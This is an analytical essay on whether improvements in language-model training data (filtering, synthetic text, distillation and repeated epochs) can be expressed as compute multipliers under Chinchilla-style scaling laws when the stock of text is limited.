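# Counting Gains from Better Training Data When AI Progress Is Measured in Compute

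## Effective compute and the ways training data can improve

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It multiplies the arithmetic a developer uses to train a model by a factor for how much the methods have improved over a fixed baseline. If a new recipe needs a third of the arithmetic that the old one needed to produce an equally good model, the developer's effective compute is three times its actual compute. The measure thus combines hardware growth and research progress in one number. Most people who use it count better training data as research progress, along with better algorithms. This is convenient but possibly wrong, because a developer with money can buy more chips, while more good text may not exist.

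### Tokens, parameters and the Chinchilla formula

A language model predicts the next *token* of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and an English token averages about 0.8 words. *Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the true next token becomes more probable. *Loss* is the model's average error on text it did not train on. In the usual logarithmic units, a loss of 2.5 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%. Loss is hard to connect with anything a user cares about, so developers also report scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

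*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. Every token costs about six operations per parameter, so for a model with N parameters that processes D tokens

C ≈ 6ND

D counts a token every time the model reads it, whereas the number of *unique tokens* counts it only once. An *epoch* is one full pass over the corpus. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes D as the number of unique tokens times the number of epochs.

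A fixed budget C leaves a choice between a large model that reads little and a small model that reads a lot. To settle it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of training data:

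L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that a given compute budget produces the lowest loss when parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion. To check this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, after which the scaling law is usually named. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute budget for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects,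 more than seven points above Gopher. The improvement required more than a trillion extra tokens but no extra compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from one of the original figures and found that the published coefficients were wrong because the first fitting routine had stopped too early. Those coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with the model the original team trained, while the refit gives about 20. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The standard error on B is more than half of B, so calculations with these values are useful mainly for illustration.

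The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter changes little with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio changes in proportion to C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the refitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by about 16%. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss from a given training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe current practice as reaching 2,000 tokens per parameter, which uses far more text than the formula recommends.

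The formula has no term for the quality of the text or for whether the model has read it before. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs in which every token was new to the model. Yet two corpora of equal length can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty and relevance, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates raw tokens from effective information. To represent a gain from better data, the formula needs either different constants or a different definition of D.

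### The curve that shifts left

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the standard picture of effective compute in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, a given recipe forms a rising line. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line is further left. The size of the shift gives the *compute multiplier*, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's result. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by this number.

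Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion fresh tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. With the refitted coefficients, the penalty for model size is 0.357, the penalty for data is 0.356, and the loss is 2.530. If the compute triples and the ratio stays at 20 tokens per parameter, the model grows to 1.73 billion parameters, the data grows to 34.6 billion tokens, and the loss falls to 2.403. If a team instead cleans up its training text, trains the small model again with the original 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP, and gets a loss of 2.403, the compute multiplier is 3, because it would have taken 3.6×10²⁰ FLOP to reach that loss without the cleanup. The small run's effective compute is therefore 3.6×10²⁰ FLOP.

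The same gain also has a *data multiplier*, which is how many times as much unique data the old recipe would need to match the new result. Here it is 1.73, if the model can grow alongside the data. So "three times the compute" already includes 73% more text, or 14.6 billion extra tokens. Finding that much extra text was not a concern when text was plentiful.

The picture also depends on the two lines being parallel. A multiplier of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP is useful for summarizing progress only if it is still about 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP, where developers train the models that people use. Ho acknowledges that the multiplier grows with the size of the run if the new line is steeper and shrinks if it is flatter.

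The definition still includes improvements to data. Ho's examples of innovations that shift the curve are rotary embeddings, which change how a model represents word order, and the filtering of training data. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page for tracking such gains, also groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques as compute efficiency. The combined gain is estimated at several-fold a year, and Ho suspects that most of it may come from data.

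### Five kinds of data gain

"Better data" covers several different things, and they draw on different resources.

| Kind of gain | What the developer does | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| More unique text | Adds documents that the model has never seen | The stock of text, or human labour and licence fees |
| Filtering and remixing | Drops poor documents, changes the shares of web pages, books and code | Discarded text, some compute for scoring, human judgement |
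| Repetition | Trains for more than one epoch | Training compute |
| Synthetic or rephrased text | Has a model write new text, often from existing documents | Compute for generation, and a model able to write it |
| Distillation | Trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one | A stronger model, and the compute that went into it |

Paying people to write new training text is too expensive to do on a large scale. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024) estimates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the large public web archive Common Crawl holds. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Commissioned writing is therefore a source of small, specialised datasets. The other way to obtain text from people is to license it. The *AI Index Report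 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites the May 2025 agreement under which Amazon may train on the New York Times.

Filtering improves the average token but shrinks the corpus. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. In one experiment they review, training on the best tenth of a web crawl produced the best model, and adding the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the best tenth. They still considered data selection an unpromising way to overcome a data shortage, because the gains they had seen were smaller than the gain from tripling the dataset. The AI Index, however, has since described pruning and curation as an increasingly important source of improvement.

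Repeating training data requires no new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that training on the same data for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on new data, but that returns fall quickly after that.

It matters whether synthetic text takes its information from a human source or from the model that writes it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, use two operations that stay close to a human source. Rephrasing keeps a document's meaning but changes its wording, grammar and order, and also removes debris from web scraping. Reformatting turns a document into another form. For example, a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method becomes a question and answer about where the method came from. The generator starts from a model with about 1 billion parameters, no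 larger than most of the models it helps to train, and Yu and Xiong reward it for staying faithful to the source. In free generation, by contrast, a strong model that writes textbook chapters from memory passes on knowledge that the training corpus may not contain, which comes close to distillation.

Comparing repeated and synthetic tokens requires a common unit. *Effective data* is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss as the tokens actually used. *Token effectiveness*, written η, is the value of one repeated or synthetic token as a fraction of a fresh token's value. If 10 billion synthetic tokens give the same loss as 4 billion fresh ones, the effective data is 4 billion tokens and η is 0.4.

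Distillation is hard to measure in effective compute because the gain depends on whether the teacher model's training is counted. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual count treats that as a multiplier of more than 30. If the teacher's training is included, though, the total is 103% of BERT's training compute, for a slightly weaker model. Which figure is right depends on whether the teacher would have existed anyway. Ho also points out that distilling an existing model does not take a developer past the frontier. It reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Synthetic data from a larger model has a milder form of the same problem, since 6ND for the smaller model leaves out the compute used for the generator.

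### When text is the binding input

An input is binding when more of it would lower the loss and more of any other input would barely help. For most of the history of language models, the binding input was compute. Training is *data-constrained* when a developer can get more compute but no more unique text of the quality it needs. The developer then uses extra compute to train larger models and make more passes over the same tokens.

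In the worked example, if no more than those 20 billion tokens exist and the model reads each one once, the data penalty stays at 0.356. By the formula, even an infinitely large model cannot get below a loss of 2.173. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the institute's summary of the 2024 paper, includes a similar toy calculation for a corpus of 300 trillion tokens. In that calculation, growing the model alone gives the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levels off.

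Yu and Xiong measure the shortage as a ratio, the available text divided by the text that a compute-optimal run would need. When the ratio falls below 1, data replaces compute as the constraint. They consider a ratio of about 0.1 realistic for the next generation of frontier models, reasoning that 100 times more compute calls for 10 times more text.

Villalobos and colleagues' central estimates are 130 trillion tokens of text for Common Crawl, 510 trillion for the indexed web and 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach. The figure for the indexed web could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of the text outside the indexed web is on social media platforms and in private messages, where privacy law, low quality and rival owners keep it out of any single training run. Epoch AI discounts the indexed web for quality, then counts the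 remaining text several times because models can train on it repeatedly. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate therefore depends on methods as well as on how much text the web contains.

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues use the common estimates that web data grows by 1.03× a year and the compute spent on pre-training, the main phase of training on general text, by 4×. The compute estimate is well supported. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* has the training compute of notable models growing by 4.4× a year since 2010. More recent figures are similar, though they measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by 4× a year and OpenAI's by 3×. The text estimate is less certain. Villalobos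 and colleagues found conflicting evidence and settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year. Even at 10%, supply would grow far more slowly than demand, which doubles every year because, in Chinchilla proportions, four times the compute calls for twice the tokens.

Forecasts of when the text will run out have a mixed record. The first version of the paper, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032, or to 2027 if developers train on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. Epoch AI attributes the change to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and models could read the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these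 better ways of handling data multiplied the estimated supply by 10 to 25. The first forecast failed because of the kind of data gains that effective compute is supposed to count.

Later sources have not replaced the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, says that human-written text might run out by 2030, but that data as a whole is unlikely to because developers can turn to synthetic data and later stages of training. The AI Index still cites the range of 2026 to 2032. It reports that leading researchers already speak of "peak data", and finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for the shortage in pre-training. It also cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. If that is roughly right, human text is growing more slowly than the web. Outsiders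 cannot tell whether the leading developers have reached the limit, because those developers no longer publish the size of their training sets.

### Multiplier or separate axis

There are three candidate ways to count a data gain. The simplest treats it as a *fixed multiplier*, so cleaner text that is worth three times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP is also worth three times the compute at 10²⁵. If so, the scaling lines for the original and cleaner text would be parallel, and effective compute could include data gains without being redefined.

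A gain may instead have a *scale-dependent multiplier*. Ho allows that better data could make the line steeper, in which case small experiments understate its value. A strict filter could make small experiments overstate the gain, because a large run might exhaust the little text that passes the filter. Effective compute can still measure the gain in both cases, but the multiplier is meaningful only when reported with the size of the run.

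Better data can instead be treated as a separate axis of progress. In the example with only 20 billion tokens, read once each, no amount of compute brings the old recipe's loss below 2.173. If a better corpus brings the loss to 2.15, the gain has no finite compute multiplier, although it still has a data multiplier. Data could also be a separate axis because it may change which abilities a model gains, so that a corpus rich in code and a larger compute budget lead to models that are good at different things.

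## What scaling-law equations imply about converting data gains into compute

Under the Chinchilla formula, a data gain acts as a fixed compute multiplier when the better text is unlimited and each token of it is always worth the same number of ordinary tokens. If either condition fails, the multiplier changes with the size of the run, and with a fixed stock of text there may be no multiplier.

### Unlimited better text

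Suppose that one token of an improved corpus teaches a model as much as q tokens of the old one, whatever the model's size and however much it has already read. A model with N parameters that reads D improved tokens then has the loss

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Substituting D′ = qD gives the old formula with D′ in place of D. Processing the improved tokens takes 6ND FLOP, which equals 6ND′/q, so the new recipe reaches any given loss with 1/q of the compute. The compute multiplier is therefore q, at 10²⁰ FLOP as well as at 10²⁵. The data multiplier is also q, because the old recipe needs q times as many tokens to bring the same model to the same loss.

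All of the saving comes from training on fewer tokens, so the best number of tokens per parameter also falls by a factor of q. Besiroglu and colleagues cite scaling experiments by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality data also lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. A team that keeps the old ratio therefore misses part of the gain. In the earlier example of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on cleaner text, the compute multiplier was 3, but the refitted formula gives a q of about 3.3 for the same drop in loss. The team would get the full 3.3 only by training a larger model on fewer tokens.

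*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) bases its estimate of progress on the same substitution. It replaces N and D with "effective" parameters and data, lets both grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fits the formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every eight months. Under this method, a recipe that makes each parameter worth p old ones and each token worth q old ones has a compute multiplier of pq. Doubling p is as valuable as doubling q, as long as more text is always available.

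### A fixed stock of text

Now suppose the developer has only U unique tokens and trains on each of them once. As in the earlier example with 20 billion tokens, the loss then has a floor, which is

E + B/U^β

Close to this floor, only a much larger model can make up for the missing text. As the target approaches the floor, the compute that the old recipe needs grows without limit, and so does the compute multiplier of any recipe with a lower floor. Below the old floor, the multiplier is undefined because the old recipe can't reach the target with any amount of compute.

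Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated. With the original values, if the old corpus and the better corpus each hold 1 trillion unique tokens and q is 2, the loss floor is 1.869 for the old text and 1.838 for the better text.

| Target loss | Compute with the better text (FLOP) | Compute with the old text (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
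|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2.1×10²² | 4.2×10²² | 2.0 |
| 1.95 | 1.8×10²³ | 4.6×10²³ | 2.6 |
| 1.90 | 9.9×10²³ | 7.9×10²⁴ | 8.0 |
| 1.88 | 3.1×10²⁴ | 1.8×10²⁶ | 57 |
| 1.85 | 1.2×10²⁶ | Out of reach | None |

Down to a loss of about 2.02, the best run on the old text needs less than a trillion tokens, and the multiplier is exactly 2. Once both recipes have used all their text, it becomes

[(L − F_new)/(L − F_old)]^(1/α)

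where F_new and F_old are the two floors. With these constants 1/α is about 2.9, so every halving of the remaining distance to the old floor multiplies the old recipe's compute by nearly eight. To reach 1.88, the old recipe needs a model with 29 trillion parameters, while 515 billion are enough with the better text. Yet the better text is worth the same in every row, two old tokens for each new one. The 57 mostly reflects how close 1.88 is to the old floor.

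If the better text were unlimited, the multipliers at losses of 1.95, 1.90 and 1.88 would be about 2.7, 11 and 131. The multipliers are also very sensitive to the constants. The refitted values raise the old recipe's loss floor to about 1.90. The multiplier at 1.95 is still about 2.6, but the old recipe can't quite reach a loss of 1.90, where the published constants give a multiplier of 8.

The choice of target has distorted real estimates too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that an earlier estimate of how fast image classifiers were becoming more efficient could vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy. This is because old models may need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match recent ones.

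When the stock of text is fixed, parameter efficiency and data efficiency are also no longer interchangeable, as they are when text is plentiful. Making each token worth two old ones lowers the floor, but making each parameter worth two old ones does not, because an infinitely large model has no size penalty to reduce. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate the two kinds of efficiency separately from published results on ImageNet, a standard image collection. They found that nearly all the algorithmic progress had made better use of compute, with no discernible effect on data efficiency. This is weak evidence about language models, because it comes from images and because the data terms were so poorly determined that the fit needed statistical assumptions to keep them realistic.

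Filtering raises q but shrinks U. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the text, the remaining text is worth qfU unfiltered tokens, so the filter lowers the loss floor only if qf is greater than 1. Suppose a filter doubles the value of each token but keeps only a quarter of the trillion tokens. Small runs get the full multiplier of 2, but the advantage is gone by a loss of about 1.97, which takes about 2.4×10²³ FLOP to reach. Training on the filtered text cannot reach a loss below 1.91, although training on the unfiltered text can. Measuring the real values of q and f requires training runs at several compute budgets.

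### A different exponent

Better text might also make the loss fall faster as data grows, which means a larger β. If text is unlimited and the developer always chooses the best model size, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−s), where

s = αβ/(α + β)

If the better corpus changes the exponent to β′ and hence the slope to s′, equating the two losses gives a compute multiplier proportional to C^(s′/s − 1), where C is the compute of the new run. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.30 steepens the slope and makes s′/s − 1 about 0.04, so a multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes 3.1 at 10²⁵. Lowering β to 0.25 would reduce the multiplier from 2 to about 1 over the same range. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) explores whether careful selection of training examples could beat power-law scaling. If it could, the multiplier would grow faster than any power of compute.

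The slope can change when the architecture changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that preceded them, on the same web text. The fitted exponents on compute were 0.093 and 0.067, and the Transformer's multiplier rose from 7.9 at an easier loss target to 29 at a harder one. Small errors in such exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the paper's estimate of the total gain at 2023 compute levels from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

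Theoretical work suggests that the data exponent depends on the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces it to the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples differ. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) presents a toy model that can produce any exponent.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) went further and predicted the exponent for real text. Its argument has three steps.

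- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). In a corpus of P tokens, sampling noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√P. The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/2c).
- More context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context approaches its limit as n^(−h).
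- If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach, the loss above the limit shrinks as P^(−h/2c).

Both c and h can be measured, so the predicted exponent has no free parameters. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, h is 0.325 and c is 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, h is 0.265 and c is 0.94, giving 0.141. The learning curves of small Transformers trained on each corpus agreed with these predictions.

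That is impressive for a theory with no free parameters, but it does not show that cleaning a corpus raises β. Each exponent describes how quickly a model learns to predict more of the same text, whereas a developer wants to know whether training on different text changes the curve on one fixed test. The experiments also tested only links across a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and very long contexts.

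Many architectures may share the exponents of a dataset and differ only in the constant in front. If so, switching between those architectures would give a fixed compute multiplier, while changing the data could give one that varies with scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, though theory only partly explains this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data, since preprocessing and the way a network learns can change them. Some architectures also have different exponents, as the gap between LSTMs and Transformers shows.

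The exponents are also hard to measure. When Besiroglu and colleagues refit the Chinchilla scaling law, β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, four times the shift in the example above. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in perhaps the most widely used fitting method, which fits a parabola to runs of equal compute. And when Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, their models predicted held-out results about as well as the version they preferred, so a steeper line fits the historical record about as well as a shifted one.

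### Quality as a number

To tell a shift from a change of slope, an experimenter has to vary the quality and the quantity of text together. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, did this by damaging text on purpose. They added a quality parameter Q, which is 1 for clean text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

The last term equals the ordinary data penalty for D × Q^(γ/β) tokens. The law therefore assumes that multiplying quality by a given factor always has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by a corresponding fixed factor. With unlimited text, cleaning a corpus would then give the same compute multiplier at every scale.

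Subramanyam and colleagues treated C4, a cleaned web crawl, as perfect text. To lower its quality to 0.75, they picked a quarter of the samples and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. They trained the same small model 63 times, with three runs for each combination of seven quality levels and three corpus sizes (100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens). Another 63 runs tested translation from English to German, where they replaced tokens with blanks instead of random tokens.

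For language modelling the fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Subramanyam and colleagues interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that effective data falls more slowly than quality. But in their own derivation γ already includes β as a factor, so effective data scales as Q^(γ/β). That exponent is about 1.0 for language modelling and 0.7 for translation. Halving Q therefore halves the effective data in language modelling. Since a quarter of the tokens are wrong when Q is 0.5, random tokens do about twice as much harm as removing the same number of good ones.

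The reported losses fit a constant exchange rate less well at the largest corpus size. Lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss by about 0.30 at 100 million tokens and 0.13 at 1 billion, close to what the fitted law predicts. At 10 billion tokens it raised the loss by 0.09, while the law predicts 0.05. A curve through the clean runs suggests that the damaged text was worth about half as much as clean text at the two smaller sizes, but only about a third as much at the largest. The data multiplier for clean text would then grow from 2 to almost 3. Three corpus sizes and one model are too few to establish whether the multiplier grows with corpus size or stays constant.

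It's doubtful how much we can learn about real differences in quality from random tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues compared numerical representations of the clean and damaged samples and found that similarity fell steadily as the noise increased. This confirms that the noise destroys meaning, but not that ordinary bad text is bad in the same way. A spam page or the thousandth copy of a licence agreement is fluent but teaches the model little that is new or useful. Real curation also tries to improve on text like C4, whereas these experiments make it worse. And because adding noise leaves the size of the corpus unchanged, the experiments avoid the trade-off between q and f that makes filtering difficult. They are best read as showing that, at small scale, one kind of damage acts roughly like a loss of tokens.

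### Choosing the baseline

When text is scarce, there is more than one version of the old recipe to compare the new one with.

One option is to compare with the old recipe given unlimited fresh text, which yields a finite multiplier for any loss above E. If the better text is also unlimited, the multiplier is q. But if the better corpus holds only a trillion tokens, as in the worked example, the multiplier falls from 2.0 at a loss of 1.95 to 1.4 at 1.90, 0.87 at 1.88 and 0.07 at 1.85. At 1.85, a developer who used better text to reach an otherwise unattainable loss would appear to have become 14 times less efficient. The comparison is with a run that nobody could carry out, because the extra text does not exist.

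The other option is to limit the old recipe to the text that actually exists. This gives the multipliers of 8 and 57, and then no finite answer. I think this is the more realistic baseline for a developer who has run out of text, but it can't give a single efficiency figure to multiply by compute.

The old recipe could also make better use of the same stock by training on it repeatedly or paraphrasing it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, add these repeated or paraphrased tokens to the formula at a discount and find that their total contribution levels off. However much compute the developer spends, U tokens are worth at most U(1 + R*) fresh ones, where R* depends on the model size, the corpus and the method. Reusing the data therefore lowers the floor without removing it. If extra passes could at best double the value of the old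 trillion tokens, the floor would drop from 1.869 to 1.838, and a loss of 1.85 would have a finite multiplier. Other fitted laws for repeated tokens, such as the one in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), add a penalty for overfitting, so the answer also depends on which law is right.

The same ambiguity affects algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but makes no progress when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. They therefore treat the multiplier as a function of compute, which may be undefined where the older method has stopped improving. *The Economics of Recursive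 Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that a model for forecasting automated AI research is misspecified if it uses a single multiplier, because algorithmic progress has so far favoured large scales.

### What the algebra cannot settle

The equations can't show whether q stays constant as runs grow, how much text of a given quality exists, or whether better text changes β. They also assume that both recipes are evaluated on the same test. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their experiments partly because loss depends on the dataset used to measure it. The estimates of E they collected from different studies range from 1.68 to 2.01, a spread wider than the entire data penalty of 0.18 at the old floor in the worked example. A team that cleans its test text along with its training text could therefore lower its loss without improving its model.

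Even on a shared test, a result at one scale is consistent with all three cases. Distinguishing them requires measuring the gain at several compute budgets, and such evidence is scarce for released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, assumes that better methods shift the line of capability against compute without changing its slope. It acknowledges that the slope might change and leaves the measurement to future work.

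## Experiments on repeated data

When text is scarce, the simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same corpus again. The value of those extra passes determines how low the old recipe's loss can go, and therefore how large a compute multiplier a better corpus gets. In four sets of experiments, a second pass helped almost as much as fresh text, and later passes helped less. The results differ on how quickly the benefit falls and what it depends on.

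### A ceiling on effective data

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on parts of the web crawl C4. Each run repeated its whole corpus and reshuffled it after every epoch. The smaller corpora were subsets of the larger ones, so the runs differed in the amount of text but hardly in the kind of text.

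Their formula assumes that every time a model reads a token, it learns a fixed fraction δ of what that token still has to teach. If the first reading is worth 1, the second is worth 1 − δ, the third (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding up the readings and approximating the sum with an exponential gives the effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so eight epochs means R = 7.
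- R* is a fitted constant, equal to (1 − δ)/δ, that sets how soon repetition stops helping.
- D′ is the effective data, which takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula.

When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), as if every token were new. As R grows, the exponential shrinks to zero and D′ levels off at U(1 + R*). A fit to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.4, which means each reading is worth about 6% less than the one before. No number of epochs makes the corpus worth more than about 16 times its size in fresh text. Four epochs make it worth 3.7 times its size, and sixteen make it worth 10.6 times.

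The best-known result is that training for four epochs on the same data does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Benchmark scores also fell only slightly with four epochs, but they fell further with more. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same total number of tokens, averaged 20.9 across 19 tasks after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

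The loss curve is nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in data. With the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used, a 0.5% higher loss corresponds to about 17% less fresh text. Training for four epochs is a good option for a developer who has run out of text, but it doesn't work quite as well as training on more fresh text.

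At the other extreme, the team trained 93 models on 100 million tokens, varying the model size and number of epochs. The compute-optimal model for a single pass over that corpus has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss, less than half of the single-pass loss, came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs. The paper says this took about 7,000 times as much compute as the one-epoch run, but multiplying the stated increases gives at most 3,600. In either case, a model learns only part of what it could from a single pass over a small corpus, and learning the rest takes far more compute.

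Beyond that point, adding more parameters or epochs raised the loss again. The formula can't reproduce this because D′ never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs with rising loss from the fit. They reasoned that better training settings should prevent the increase and that a developer can always stop training early.

### Repetition that raises the loss

Lovelace and colleagues included the harm in their scaling law. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the one-epoch runs. Then they used it to predict the loss of the longer runs as if every repeated token were fresh, and examined the gap between prediction and result. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was wider for larger models and smaller corpora. The simplest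 law they fitted to it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens at full value. The last term is a penalty for *overfitting*, where a model memorises details of its training text that do not help it predict other text. The penalty is the number of repeats times the number of parameters per unique token, times a fitted constant P of 0.023. It is zero for a single epoch and grows with each further epoch, while the benefit of each extra epoch shrinks, so every model has a number of epochs beyond which its loss rises. With the fitted constants, a model with 500 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens does best at about ten epochs, and a model with 2 billion parameters at about four.

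This law explains 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. It also does better on the runs that Muennighoff's team published, explaining 94% compared with 84%. But its advantage depends on the training settings. *Weight decay* pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation. With ten times the usual weight decay, P falls by about 70%, and the effective-data formula also explains 95% of the variation. The effective-data formula therefore works well for runs that overfit only a little. By contrast, using a more strictly filtered version of FineWeb changed P by only 5%.

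### A discount that depends on the run

Qin and colleagues kept the ceiling but allowed it to vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens. They worked with token effectiveness, η, which for repetition is the average value of all the repeated tokens:

η = (R*/R)·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

This is the effective-data formula again, except that R* is no longer a constant:

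R* = K·(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

The fit gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Because both exponents are negative, repetition adds less for larger models and for models with more unique tokens per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters. Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters gives an R* of about 2, so repetition can never make the corpus worth more than about three times its size. Letting R* vary reduced the typical error on held-out runs by more than a quarter.

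When the law is rewritten in terms of corpus size, the two exponents nearly cancel, leaving R* proportional to U^(−0.42)·N^(0.01). For a given corpus, model size hardly affects R*, but making the corpus ten times larger cuts R* by 62%. Both results are hard to reconcile with the overfitting penalty, which increases with model size and decreases with corpus size. The exponent ρ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.15.

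Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured η without assuming a formula for it. For each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained one-epoch runs on different amounts of text to get a curve of loss against fresh tokens. For every run on repeated text, they then used the curve to find how much fresh text the same model would need to reach the same loss.

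A separate model with 59 million parameters illustrates the conversion. After training on 25 billion tokens twice, it had the loss that its one-epoch curve gives for 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second epoch was therefore equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh tokens, and η was 21.2/25, or 0.85.

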